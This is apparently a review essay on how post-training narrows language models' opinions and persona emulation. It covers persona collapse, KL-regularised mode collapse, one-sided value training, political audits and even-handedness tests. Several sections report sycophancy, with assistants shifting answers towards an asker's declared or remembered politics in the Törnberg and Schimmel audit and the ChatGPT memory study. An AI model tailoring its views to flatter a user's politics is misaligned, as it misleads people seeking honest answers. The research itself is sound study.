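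When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, this version answered 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents. That is the most common answer worldwide, but the average was 2.23 among Nigerian respondents and 3.44 among Kenyans. GPT-4o had no training on the survey, and its answers also did not vary. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state percentages for each profile and drew answers from those, the spread on this question was 1.02 times the human spread. GPT-4o could evidently estimate how much people disagree, even though its own answers did not show that disagreement. An assistant reluctant to speak for someone who condones violence might behave this way. On how important family is, however, drawing from stated percentages produced twice the human spread.

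Ziaei also tried prior mixing, which replaces a random 5 percent of the survey-trained model's answers with another model's. On data held back for this test, the overall spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and the Wasserstein distance from people's answers fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. Nigeria's spread rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Ziaei concludes that mixing outputs cannot recover most of the loss. But the second model was Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller assistant that matched only 39 percent of respondents, so some of the regained spread is probably noise. Mixing in answers from the Llama base model, which had enough spread in every group of countries, would have been a better test.

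### Personas that crowd together

Ziaei's profiles were short, and more detailed ones might help. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight post-trained models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, politics, occupation and hobbies. The models answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They call the tendency of different personas to behave alike "persona collapse".

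Each set of answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions. Coverage is the share of people who have at least one persona near them, where "near" depends on how close that person is to other people. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the eight models. Similar respondents differed in an estimated 14.4 independent ways among people, and in 4.6 to 7.3 for seven of the models. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, reached 22.3 but had the lowest coverage, so its answers varied a lot without resembling people's. Adding more personas barely improved any model.

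The personas came from many countries, while the comparison group was all American, which may account for some of the poor coverage. However, when Qwen3 32B received profiles of those Americans, its answers still formed separate clusters.

Models that followed their instructions most closely exaggerated the most. Xiao and colleagues compared personas high on a trait with personas low on it, measuring the gap between their scores in standard deviations within each group. Every model that ranked the personas nearly correctly had a gap above 6, and Qwen3 32B had one of 13.7. The paper contrasts this with human group differences, where 2 already counts as huge. That comparison is too strict because it uses groups such as men and women, who were not chosen for their personality. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds on a trait are about 4 apart on the same measure,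 which is still well below the gaps for these models.

Other attributes hardly mattered. On 131 moral scenarios, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in answers. In the Pew experiment, by contrast, where the prompt gave one attribute and the questions were about economics, assistants exaggerated political differences. Whether an assistant exaggerates an attribute's effect or ignores the attribute seems to depend on the task and on what else the prompt contains.

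Two further results fit neither explanation well. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, answered "3" to 84 percent of the personality items but used the five options on the moral scenarios more evenly than any other model. A general loss of variety should have affected both tasks. CoSER-Llama-8B also began as an ordinary Llama assistant, and its training on literary characters cut its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. If having a single character were what limited coverage, practice at playing many others should have raised it. The study included no base models, so it cannot show how much of the collapse post-training caused.

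*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) also found that extra detail adds little. Yao put 100 open-ended questions to seven assistants and measured how far apart the opinions in their answers were. Giving each simulated respondent an occupation in one sentence produced most of the gain in variety. Adding age, race and location sometimes reduced the variety, and a 150-word life story improved on the single sentence only modestly. A higher temperature or an instruction to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Variety may therefore depend more on who is speaking than on how randomly the model picks its words, though Yao compared 20 different prompts, one per occupation, with one prompt repeated 20 times, and different prompts would produce more varied answers even if this were not so.

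### Topics that post-training promotes and suppresses

The loss of variety also affects which subjects come up when an assistant answers as itself. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best solution to the climate crisis, wording the question 64 ways and collecting 50 answers to each wording. They sorted the solutions into 48 topics and estimated how post-training changed the odds that an answer mentions each topic.

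Renewable energy gained the most. Its odds of being mentioned were about 45 times as high in large post-trained models as in small base models. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20 percent of its answers, odds 45 times as high would correspond to about 92 percent, so the result does not mean that renewables came up 45 times as often, although the paper describes it in nearly those terms. Nuclear energy, social and political approaches, and alternative economic systems all became less likely to be mentioned. Four newer commercial assistants mentioned nuclear power more again, but alternative economic systems even less. On poverty and homelessness, post-training made models more likely to mention universal basic income and retraining for workers, and less likely to mention landlord and pension reform.

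Because the shift went in the same direction across eight families, people who consult several assistants may not get a wide range of views. The shared direction is weaker evidence about the cause, because a general loss of variety could have made answers that the base models already favoured more common, as in Parikh's one-word answers. The wording may also have contributed, because many prompts asked for a "concrete" solution in one sentence, and an assistant that follows instructions closely will name a technology more readily than a change of economic system.

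### An experiment to separate the explanations

*Emulate or Estimate?* proposes finding the training stage at which emulation loses its variety, and checking whether simulated respondents share internal features with the assistant. Some evidence now exists on both. Ziaei traced the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning in one model. Danilov and colleagues' feature study found much overlap with the assistant in characters played on instruction, and little in characters in stories. But supervised fine-tuning teaches a character and narrows the output at the same time, so Ziaei's result doesn't separate the two effects, and shared features may not be what makes the answers alike.

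Two other studies changed only part of what post-training provides. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) removed the chat template from the prompts given to five post-trained models, leaving the models themselves unchanged. The outputs became more varied in 41 of 45 comparisons, though these covered stories, explanations and invented news rather than opinions. Even plain labels for the user and the assistant reduced variety. The models had therefore kept some of their variety after post-training, but a cue that the assistant was about to speak suppressed it. The cue might bring out a character, or just the narrow writing style the models had learned in that format.

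Naous and colleagues showed that further training need not narrow the range of a model's output. They scored opening messages by how few words the messages shared. A base model they trained on real users' messages scored 94.6 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for real users and 74.4 percent for GPT-4o playing a user. But the training data came from thousands of people, so it differed from an assistant's training data both in how many characters it represented and in how varied the text was.

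An experiment could separate the effect of training on a single character from the effect of training on uniform replies. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on replies from a single assistant character, with many different good replies to each prompt, and another copy on replies from thousands of people, with only one kind of reply to each prompt. Both copies would then answer the Pew questions as respondents, with the same instructions and sampling settings. If the single character limits how well a model emulates people, the first copy should do worse. If the cause is a general loss of variety, the second copy should do worse, and it should also be worse at picking random numbers.

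Steering an existing assistant would take fewer resources. Researchers could push it away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis while it answers as a respondent, and push it equally hard in random directions as a control. More varied survey answers would support the bottleneck explanation only if they also moved closer to people's answers, because steering can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. Jeong and colleagues steered a model towards the user's role and asked it when real users would give up on a conversation. Steering raised the share of conversations it expected users to abandon from 48 to 67 percent, but the model identified the right moment no more often.

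## Training a model towards one side of a disagreement

Developers train released assistants for many purposes at once, so a comparison with the base model can't show which part of the training narrowed an assistant's opinions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated one possible cause by training models towards one side of a single disagreement, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. They tested copies saved at successive points in the training. The favoured view soon dominated the models' ordinary answers, and the models became worse at answering from the opposite view when told to.

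The researchers caution that developers don't make assistants this way. Real post-training mixes many aims and values, some of which may offset one another. The experiment shows what a one-sided signal can do to a model, but it doesn't estimate how much of this has happened to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Questions with two reasonable answers

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible answers each. They follow six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures:

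| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal say, leaders open to challenge | Deference to hierarchy |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Individual choice |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Predictability and clear structure |
| Achievement | Cooperation and quality of life | Competition and material success |
| Long-term orientation | Tradition and present benefits | Persistence and future benefits |
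| Indulgence | Restraint | Enjoyment |

One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Neither answer is wrong, so a model that could give both before training and only one afterwards has lost the ability to give a valid answer.

Dierking and colleagues trained on 1,417 of the questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work or family. They trained a separate copy of the model towards each pole of each dimension, so most results are averages over 12 copies. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers, on Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant, so "starting model" here means the model before this extra training, whether or not it was a base model.

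Each copy took three tests. In the default test, the prompt names no perspective, and default collapse is the share of questions on which the model chooses the trained side. In the steering test, the prompt describes one pole as a principle and instructs the model to follow it without exception. In the recognition test, the prompt describes a pole and instructs the model to pick the answer that fits it, regardless of its own preference. A question counts as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model gets it right for both poles, so random guessing would score 25 percent and always choosing the same side would score 0.

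### Default collapse and steerability loss

The table shows Llama 3.1 before and after supervised fine-tuning. Its last column covers recognition training, a remedy the researchers tried afterwards. For the free-text rows, the models answered in their own words, and a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the trained or requested side.

| Llama 3.1, test questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
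|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Both poles recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default position | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: following an instruction | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Default collapse was just as strong on topics left out of training. On work and on family, the trained copies preferred the trained side on 99 percent of questions and remained steerable on about 1 percent. The persona selection model would predict this, since examples about education or the arts would also be evidence of how the same speaker approaches work. Alternatively, the models may have learned to pick out vocabulary shared by the answers for one pole, since GPT-4 wrote all the questions. Shared vocabulary can't fully explain the free-text results, because those prompts offered no answers to choose from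 and the models still moved about 70 percent of the way from neutral to the trained extreme.

The free-text results also show that the multiple-choice test exaggerates the loss of steerability. Late in training, the copies followed instructions to answer from both poles on only 0.7 percent of multiple-choice questions. When told to argue for the opposite view in their own words, the same copies averaged 4.89, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side of neutral.

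A model can have a one-sided default without losing steerability. In the DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the model's default opinions collapsed almost entirely to one side at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80 percent under the weakest training pressure and fell below 25 percent under the strongest. A survey of an assistant's unprompted opinions is therefore a poor guide to how well it could answer as someone else.

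Released models show a milder loss of a related ability. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) had models predict the next item from earlier examples, such as a person's previous survey answers. Across three model families and many tasks, the post-trained version was significantly less accurate than the base version in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Post-training lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons on tests of general ability, so it had not made the models worse at using examples in general.

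### Why a small preference becomes a near-uniform answer

RLHF and DPO both aim for the answer probabilities that maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is 0 when they are identical. The number β sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the penalty for moving away from the model's starting probabilities. A low β keeps the model near those probabilities even if other answers get a higher reward, but if β is high enough, a slightly higher reward can cause a large change.

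Suppose a question allows two stances, A and B. Shifting a little probability from B to A gains the difference in reward. It costs 1/β times the amount by which the log odds of A already exceed their starting value. The best balance is where the gain equals the cost:

log odds of A after training = log odds before + β × (reward of A − reward of B)

Written for any number of answers, this becomes

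probability after training ∝ probability before × exp(β × reward)

The rule has the same shape as the persona selection model's, with a starting weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the training signal. Here the factor is exponential, so equal steps in reward multiply the odds. With a reward gap of only 0.2, stance A ends up with these shares:

| β | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share, starting from 50% | A's share, starting from 20% |
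|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% | 65% |
| 25 | 148 | 99.3% | 97% |

A reward model would learn a gap of 0.2 from a nearly even split among the people rating the answers. Reward models usually assume that raters prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), which is 55 percent for a gap of 0.2. At β = 1, a model that started evenly split would reproduce the raters' split. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically use settings equivalent to a β of 10 to 100 (they write β for the inverse). If 80 percent of raters prefer an answer, a model that started evenly split would give that answer 99.9999 percent of the time at β = 10.

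A better training algorithm would not prevent this, because the narrow distribution is the correct solution to the objective, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). They add that two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, so this training never increases a rarer view's share relative to a more common one just because the two are equally good. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had described the extreme case, "preference collapse", in which the trained model discards minority opinions completely.

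The formula treats each stance as one answer with one reward. But a stance covers many possible answers, and a high β favours those with the highest rewards. Suppose every answer for A has a reward of 0.5, while 99 percent of the answers for B have a reward of 0 and 1 percent have a reward of 1. Starting from an even split, A gets 62 percent at β = 1 but only 40 percent at β = 10, because B's few answers with a reward of 1 now have most of the probability. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this point about sycophantic answers, whose advantage need not grow steadily with β.

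### How well the formula fits the experiment

In the RLHF runs where all the training labels favoured one side, that side was the final models' more likely answer on 52 percent of questions at β = 5, 69 percent at β = 20 and 90 percent at β = 50. The starting model already leaned clearly one way on five of the six dimensions, and the formula suggests that a low β did little because the reward has to outweigh that lean before the more likely answer changes. With a reward gap of 0.35, roughly typical of these runs, a stance that starts with a probability of 2 percent becomes the more likely answer only when β passes 11.

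The effect of β on steerability is less clear. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster at higher β. In free text, models lost more steerability the longer they were trained, but those trained at the highest β ended up more steerable (5.38 at β = 1,000) than those trained at β = 10 (4.31). The models trained at β = 10 also put only 13 percent of their probability on the two answer letters, and the judge accepted only 69 percent of their free-text answers as valid. Each setting was run only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

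Dierking's group also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preference on a random 25 or 45 percent of the training questions. With 25 percent reversed, default collapse at the highest β was 93 percent, about the same as with unanimous labels (92 percent). The reward models had generalised from the majority of questions and scored the majority side higher on almost every question. A minority view can thus disappear while the reward model is learning, before β has any effect. With 45 percent reversed, the reward models favoured the majority side on only about two thirds of the training questions, and default collapse was 70 percent. However, each question had only one label, so this simulates a population that is inconsistent across questions, not one that splits 55 to 45 on each of them.

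### Failing to recognise a view

A model might fail to follow a view because it can't tell which answer the view calls for, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. On most questions where steering failed, the models had also failed to recognise which answer the view called for. On a smaller group of questions, the models recognised both views but did not follow them, which looks more like refusal.

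To test the connection, the researchers gave the collapsed Llama models further training, called recognition training, on the single task of choosing the answer that fits a described pole, with both poles represented equally. Steerability recovered to 95 percent after a small number of updates, while 90 percent of default answers stayed on the trained side. The default weakened in some copies, and the share of default answers on the trained side fell to 35 percent in the copy trained towards tradition and present benefits.

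This quick recovery suggests that the models still knew the opposing view. Their recognition score of 11 percent also supports this. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the models must often have picked the trained side's answer whichever pole the prompt described. One-sided training may have taught them to choose that answer regardless of the rest of the prompt, and recognition training may have taught them to use the principle in the prompt again. The researchers acknowledge that the recovery may partly reflect the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. A useful control would be to train the collapsed models to choose answers by an unrelated rule, such as picking the shorter one. If this also restored steerability, the problem would lie in following instructions rather than in recognising views.

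The researchers repeated the supervised fine-tuning with Pew survey questions. They kept 719 questions on politics where very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities, each above 65 percent. A second set of 97 questions divided atheists from Protestants. They trained a separate copy of the model towards each group's answers.

| Test questions | Politics: before | After one-sided training | After recognition training | Religion: before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
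|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the trained side | 50% | 93% | 90% | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| Steerable to both groups | 46% | 31% | 66% | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| Both groups recognised | 13% | 33% | 64% | 14% | 19% | 78% |

The defaults before training are 50 percent only because the table averages the copies trained towards opposite groups. On politics, the starting model gave the liberal group's answer 82 percent of the time. Default collapse and the benefit of recognition training also appear on real survey questions, but the link between recognition and steering is weaker there. Recognition rose during one-sided training while steerability fell. Even before training, the model could answer as both groups on 46 percent of political questions but matched answers to both groups on only 13 percent. On at least a third of the questions, it could therefore answer as both groups without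 passing the recognition test. The religion results come from only 50 test questions.

### Holding expressed views near a chosen distribution

Recognition training leaves the one-sided default in place. To prevent default collapse itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which adds a second penalty to the training objective:

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model − (1/η) × KL divergence of the expressed stances from a target

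The target is a chosen mix of stances, such as half for A and half for B. A smaller η enforces this mix more strictly. The researchers prove that the best solution changes only how often each stance appears. Among answers that express the same stance, the relative probabilities stay as ordinary RLHF would set them, so the model can still learn to argue each side well.

In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 0.2 and an even start, a 50–50 target with η = 1 would hold stance A to 54.5 percent at β = 10, instead of 88 percent. A would stay below 55 percent however high β rose. The target limits the effect of the reward but doesn't remove it. With a reward gap of 2, A would still approach 88 percent as β rose.

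The implementation is less strict than the theory. One judge model decides which prompts involve the disagreement, and another rates the stance of each answer from 1 to 7. Training then compares the target with the ratings pooled across all the relevant prompts. The model could therefore answer every question one-sidedly and still match the target, as long as its answers to different questions leaned in different directions.

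The researchers tried this in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding one dimension and setting a target for another. In one run, the probability of the rewarded achievement answers rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the divergence from the target on power distance fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other, the divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because neutral answers dropped from 24 to 14 percent. The target allowed no neutral answers, so the model matched it better in that run partly by giving fewer balanced answers. The researchers leave the question of whether the method preserves steerability for future work.

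Other methods take their target from data. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty in two, so developers can control variety and closeness to the starting model separately. At one setting, the model would reproduce the raters' split, weighted by its starting probabilities. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant directly on the percentages from Pew surveys. On questions the model had not seen, its average Wasserstein distance from people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. A copy that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

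### Who chooses the distribution, and for which questions

In stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses the target. The targets in the two test runs were symmetrical patterns that the researchers made up, not measurements of anyone's views.

Using survey data instead doesn't settle whose answers the model should match. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can match a whole population and still be wrong about the groups within it. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group favour a policy. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still match the overall 50–50 split, but its total variation distance from each group would be 0.6.

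OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company consulted the public about its models' default behaviour. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's written rules, and the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. Political content was one of the areas where they differed most. OpenAI's staff then decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. The company concedes that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests it might one day define several defaults. It describes its aim as an objective default that users can override. This is closer to training for political consistency than to training towards a target mix of views, which OpenAI has not adopted.

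A target also should not apply to every question. A 50–50 split would be absurd for a question of fact, and Wu and Bodhwani note that a concentrated answer is right when the population agrees. Often it does not agree: *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that no option had more than 60 percent support in 56.8 percent of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results from many countries. But some recorded disagreement is error. In the preference data that Slocum's group used, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, much of it probably through carelessness, and favouring the majority there removes mistakes. Before choosing a target, a developer would have to separate disputes about values from noisy ratings, and could not do so from the percentages alone.

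Even a well-chosen mix may do little for a person who asks only once. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism across a population fails if individual conversations are not plural. Under a 50–50 target, each user might hear one stance at random, without knowing that others heard the opposite. An answer that sets out both views would avoid this, but the stance judge would rate it as neutral, and neutral answers had no share in either target that Dierking's group tested.

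## Political audits and the person the model thinks is asking

A developer who wants to keep a model's views near a target first has to measure them. Political audits try to do this by asking an assistant a fixed set of political questions and placing its answers on a left-right scale. Most audits place assistants somewhat left of centre. The result also depends on the form of the questions and, recent experiments show, on who appears to be asking.

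### What audits find

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tests eight models in 20 role-played situations, such as a dispute over surveillance cameras. Each has four stages that put growing pressure on the model to take a side. Three judge models score every answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative. The researchers subtract 10 from each score, multiply the result by the trait's weight and add up the weighted scores. The total can range from −100 (fully conservative) to +100 (fully liberal).

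Seven of the models averaged between 25 and 39. The paper gives three different figures for the eighth, Grok 4.1: −22.7 in the text, −7.8 in one table and −17.8 in another. The −7.8 is not significantly different from zero, because Grok's scores varied widely between situations. It is safer to conclude that Grok scored well to the right of the other seven than that it is conservative.

The judges scored a deliberately balanced answer at +15.5, so zero is not neutral on this test. Relative to that score, the seven models lean left by about 9 to 23 points on a 200-point scale. A model can also have a liberal total without answering every question liberally. None of the eight models approved of teaching gender theory in elementary schools, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet opposed a $25 minimum wage.

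Part of the lean comes from the assistant's manner. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as a liberal trait and "moral certainty" as a conservative one, so an assistant that weighs both sides carefully gets liberal points whatever the issue. In the trait-by-trait table, these two traits add 6.7 points to Claude's total of 27.6 and take 7.7 points off Grok's, which accounts for about a third of the gap between the two models. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the model's own tendencies from those of the character it is playing.

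Answer format is an older problem. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues warned that models answer the Political Compass Test differently when they have to pick an option than when they can write freely. The test, a popular online questionnaire, has 62 propositions and places people on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

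In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each model in 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order to measure how much these choices affect the result. The larger models leaned left and libertarian on average, but changing the language often moved the result by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Option order can matter much more, since a model that ignored the propositions and always picked the first option in the standard order would score +4.4 towards authoritarian.

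Debevc and colleagues cancelled this effect by averaging over reversed orders, which puts such a model at the centre. A central score can therefore come from moderate views or from ignoring the questions. Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre, and half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, the share expected by chance, compared with about 70 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

Results also changed when models wrote an answer first and then chose the option that matched it. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen models scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than when they chose an option directly, although only 12 prompt combinations per model allow an exact comparison.

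Persona prompts had the largest effects. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on the economic axis by default, +6.9 when prompted to answer as a supporter of free markets and −7.4 as a Marxist. A centrist persona mostly made answers milder. With it, the share of economic propositions on which Gemma 3 27B chose a "strongly" option fell from 61 to 21 percent, but the share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71 to 64 percent.

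### Askers who declare a party

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the information the model had about the asker. In April 2026, it tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz on political types and 1,540 Pew survey questions. For the survey questions, it used Wasserstein distance to check whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

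When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three tests. A tendency to agree does not explain the Political Compass result, because agreeing counts as right-wing on 36 of the propositions and as left-wing on only 20, so a model that agreed with everything would score to the right. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of all the survey questions, and on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 that divide the parties most.

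The researchers then opened each of those 500 questions with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. On the Political Compass Test, every model except GPT-4o moved to the right of centre. When the opening said "progressive Democrat" instead, the share of answers closer to Democrats rose to between 85 and 93 percent.

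The rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one on the paper's main measure. This ratio is fragile because the models started close to Democrats and had little room to move closer. When the researchers averaged four runs, the leftward shift in distance from Democrats fell to zero, so the ratio was no longer meaningful. The rightward shift was large in every run.

Törnberg and Schimmel also tried three askers with no declared politics, using the 30 most partisan questions. The table gives the average distance between the six models' answers and Democrats' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

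| Who is asking | Distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| A progressive Democrat | 0.19 |
| A student doing civics homework | 0.25 |
| No information | 0.26 |
| A retiree filling in a survey | 0.29 |
| An ordinary American answering a survey | 0.29 |
| A conservative Republican | 0.72 |

### Is the lean deference to an imagined asker?

A model may infer who is asking even when the prompt doesn't say. When asked to describe the person behind the default prompt, the models described a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst 94 percent of the time. In another test, the models first had to say which option the asker wanted to hear, then give their own answer. By default they named the Democratic-coded option, the one that Democrats favour most relative to Republicans, 75 percent of the time. The figure was 87 percent for a declared progressive and 19 percent for a declared conservative.

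Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly measures the model's deference to an imagined asker who expects liberal answers. They doubt that anyone could define a truly neutral prompt, and they don't claim that the model's political lean would disappear with one.

The 75 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's own lean might explain what it expects of the asker. A model that finds the Democratic-coded answer more reasonable might assume that the asker does too. The models' descriptions also put the imagined asker near the political center on average, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

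The non-partisan askers test more directly whether most of the lean came from deference to a liberal academic. If it did, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed most of it. The retiree moved the answers by only 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican, so the default lean seems to be mostly the assistant's own. In the main experiment, an asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI systems also made almost no difference. This could be because the models already answered as if a researcher were asking, or because their answers didn't change for any asker who gave no sign of their politics.

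Another possible explanation for the large shift with conservative askers is that the models read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers reply that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right, and argue that models following an instruction would have shown the opposite pattern. But if all six had followed the instruction and ended up in about the same place, those that started furthest left would also have moved furthest. Stronger evidence against this explanation comes from another condition, in which the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That claim includes no instruction to take on a role, yet the answers still moved to the right, though by less.

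These models adapt to an asker whose politics they know, and this tendency is part of the assistant's character. Post-training can strengthen it, as preference training did in Olmo 3. A person who holds liberal views and dislikes contradicting people would also give different answers to different questioners. To describe that person, we would have to measure at least what they say to a stranger and how far they shift for someone whose views they know. A single audit score gives only the first measurement, so two assistants with the same score could behave very differently with conservative users.

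Deference also varies with the kind of request. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested several assistants on 50 public-policy questions. When a user asked for arguments for one side, every model supplied them, whatever its own position. When the user wanted advice on a real decision, the models responded less to the user's stated preference, but their own positions influenced the answers as much as before. A survey prompt that invites agreement may therefore overstate how readily an assistant defers when giving advice.

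The assistants differed most when the question was hypothetical. Grok relied more on its own position, while GPT, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user. Claude Sonnet and Meta's Muse did little of either. All of them could argue either side on request, so the differences reflect how each assistant tends to behave rather than what it can do. Developers do not seem to have converged on this part of an assistant's character.

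### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

Few users state their party before asking a question, but an assistant with memory may have learned it from earlier conversations. Some researchers study this with simulated users. *AI Pandering* (2026), for example, had language models with different political personas talk to ChatGPT and Grok. Assistants imitate real users poorly, so an audit of real accounts is more informative.

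The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton researchers. In the last four days before the midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with the memory setting hidden.

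ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers used the difference in slant between the two memory-off answers as a baseline. Memory-on and memory-off answers differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's party. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly differed. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote.

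These preliminary results show that ChatGPT adapts to real users' politics, but only very slightly on average. They are compatible with the much larger shifts in the survey experiment, because most of the Princeton questions asked for information rather than the model's view, and no one stated a party in the prompt. Some participants may never have discussed politics with ChatGPT, so the average could understate the shift for those who had. The comparison may also miss some personalisation, because a model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

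### A preference for existing policies

A model's answer to a policy question can also depend on whether the question presents the policy as already existing. Wynes, Shah and Milardović tested this effect in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, which the University of Waterloo summarised in *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). The chatbots favoured going ahead with a plan 70 percent of the time when it was already in place, but 34 percent of the time when it was new.

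ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how the researchers isolated the effect with 24 policy dilemmas on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off in each dilemma from 1 to 100 percent. Six chatbots answered every version twice, once with the policy as a new proposal and once with it already in force. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against introducing the pause, but also against repealing one already in force.

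Differences between the six chatbots explained only 6.2 percent of the variation in their answers, so the habit seems to be widely shared. A left–right scale would not reveal it. An assistant could seem to oppose environmental protection when a question proposes a new rule and to support it when a question proposes repealing one. An audit's result could then depend on how many of its questions propose left-wing changes and how many propose right-wing ones.

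A tendency to say "no" could explain some of this, since "no" is the answer to both versions of the turbine question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes another study, in which models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and also leaned towards "no" when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". Asking whether to keep the pause would separate the two explanations, because a model that prefers existing policies would say "yes". The effect also isn't universal, as ScholarPeer reports that the chatbots showed no strong preference for the status quo in their advice on recipes and home heating.

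### Developers' tests of even-handedness

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests that measure political bias without placing a model on a left–right scale. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* rates single answers for five kinds of biased writing, and an answer is neutral if it shows none of them. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposite sides of a dispute. A model is even-handed if it treats both requests alike, helping with both when they are acceptable and declining both when they aren't.

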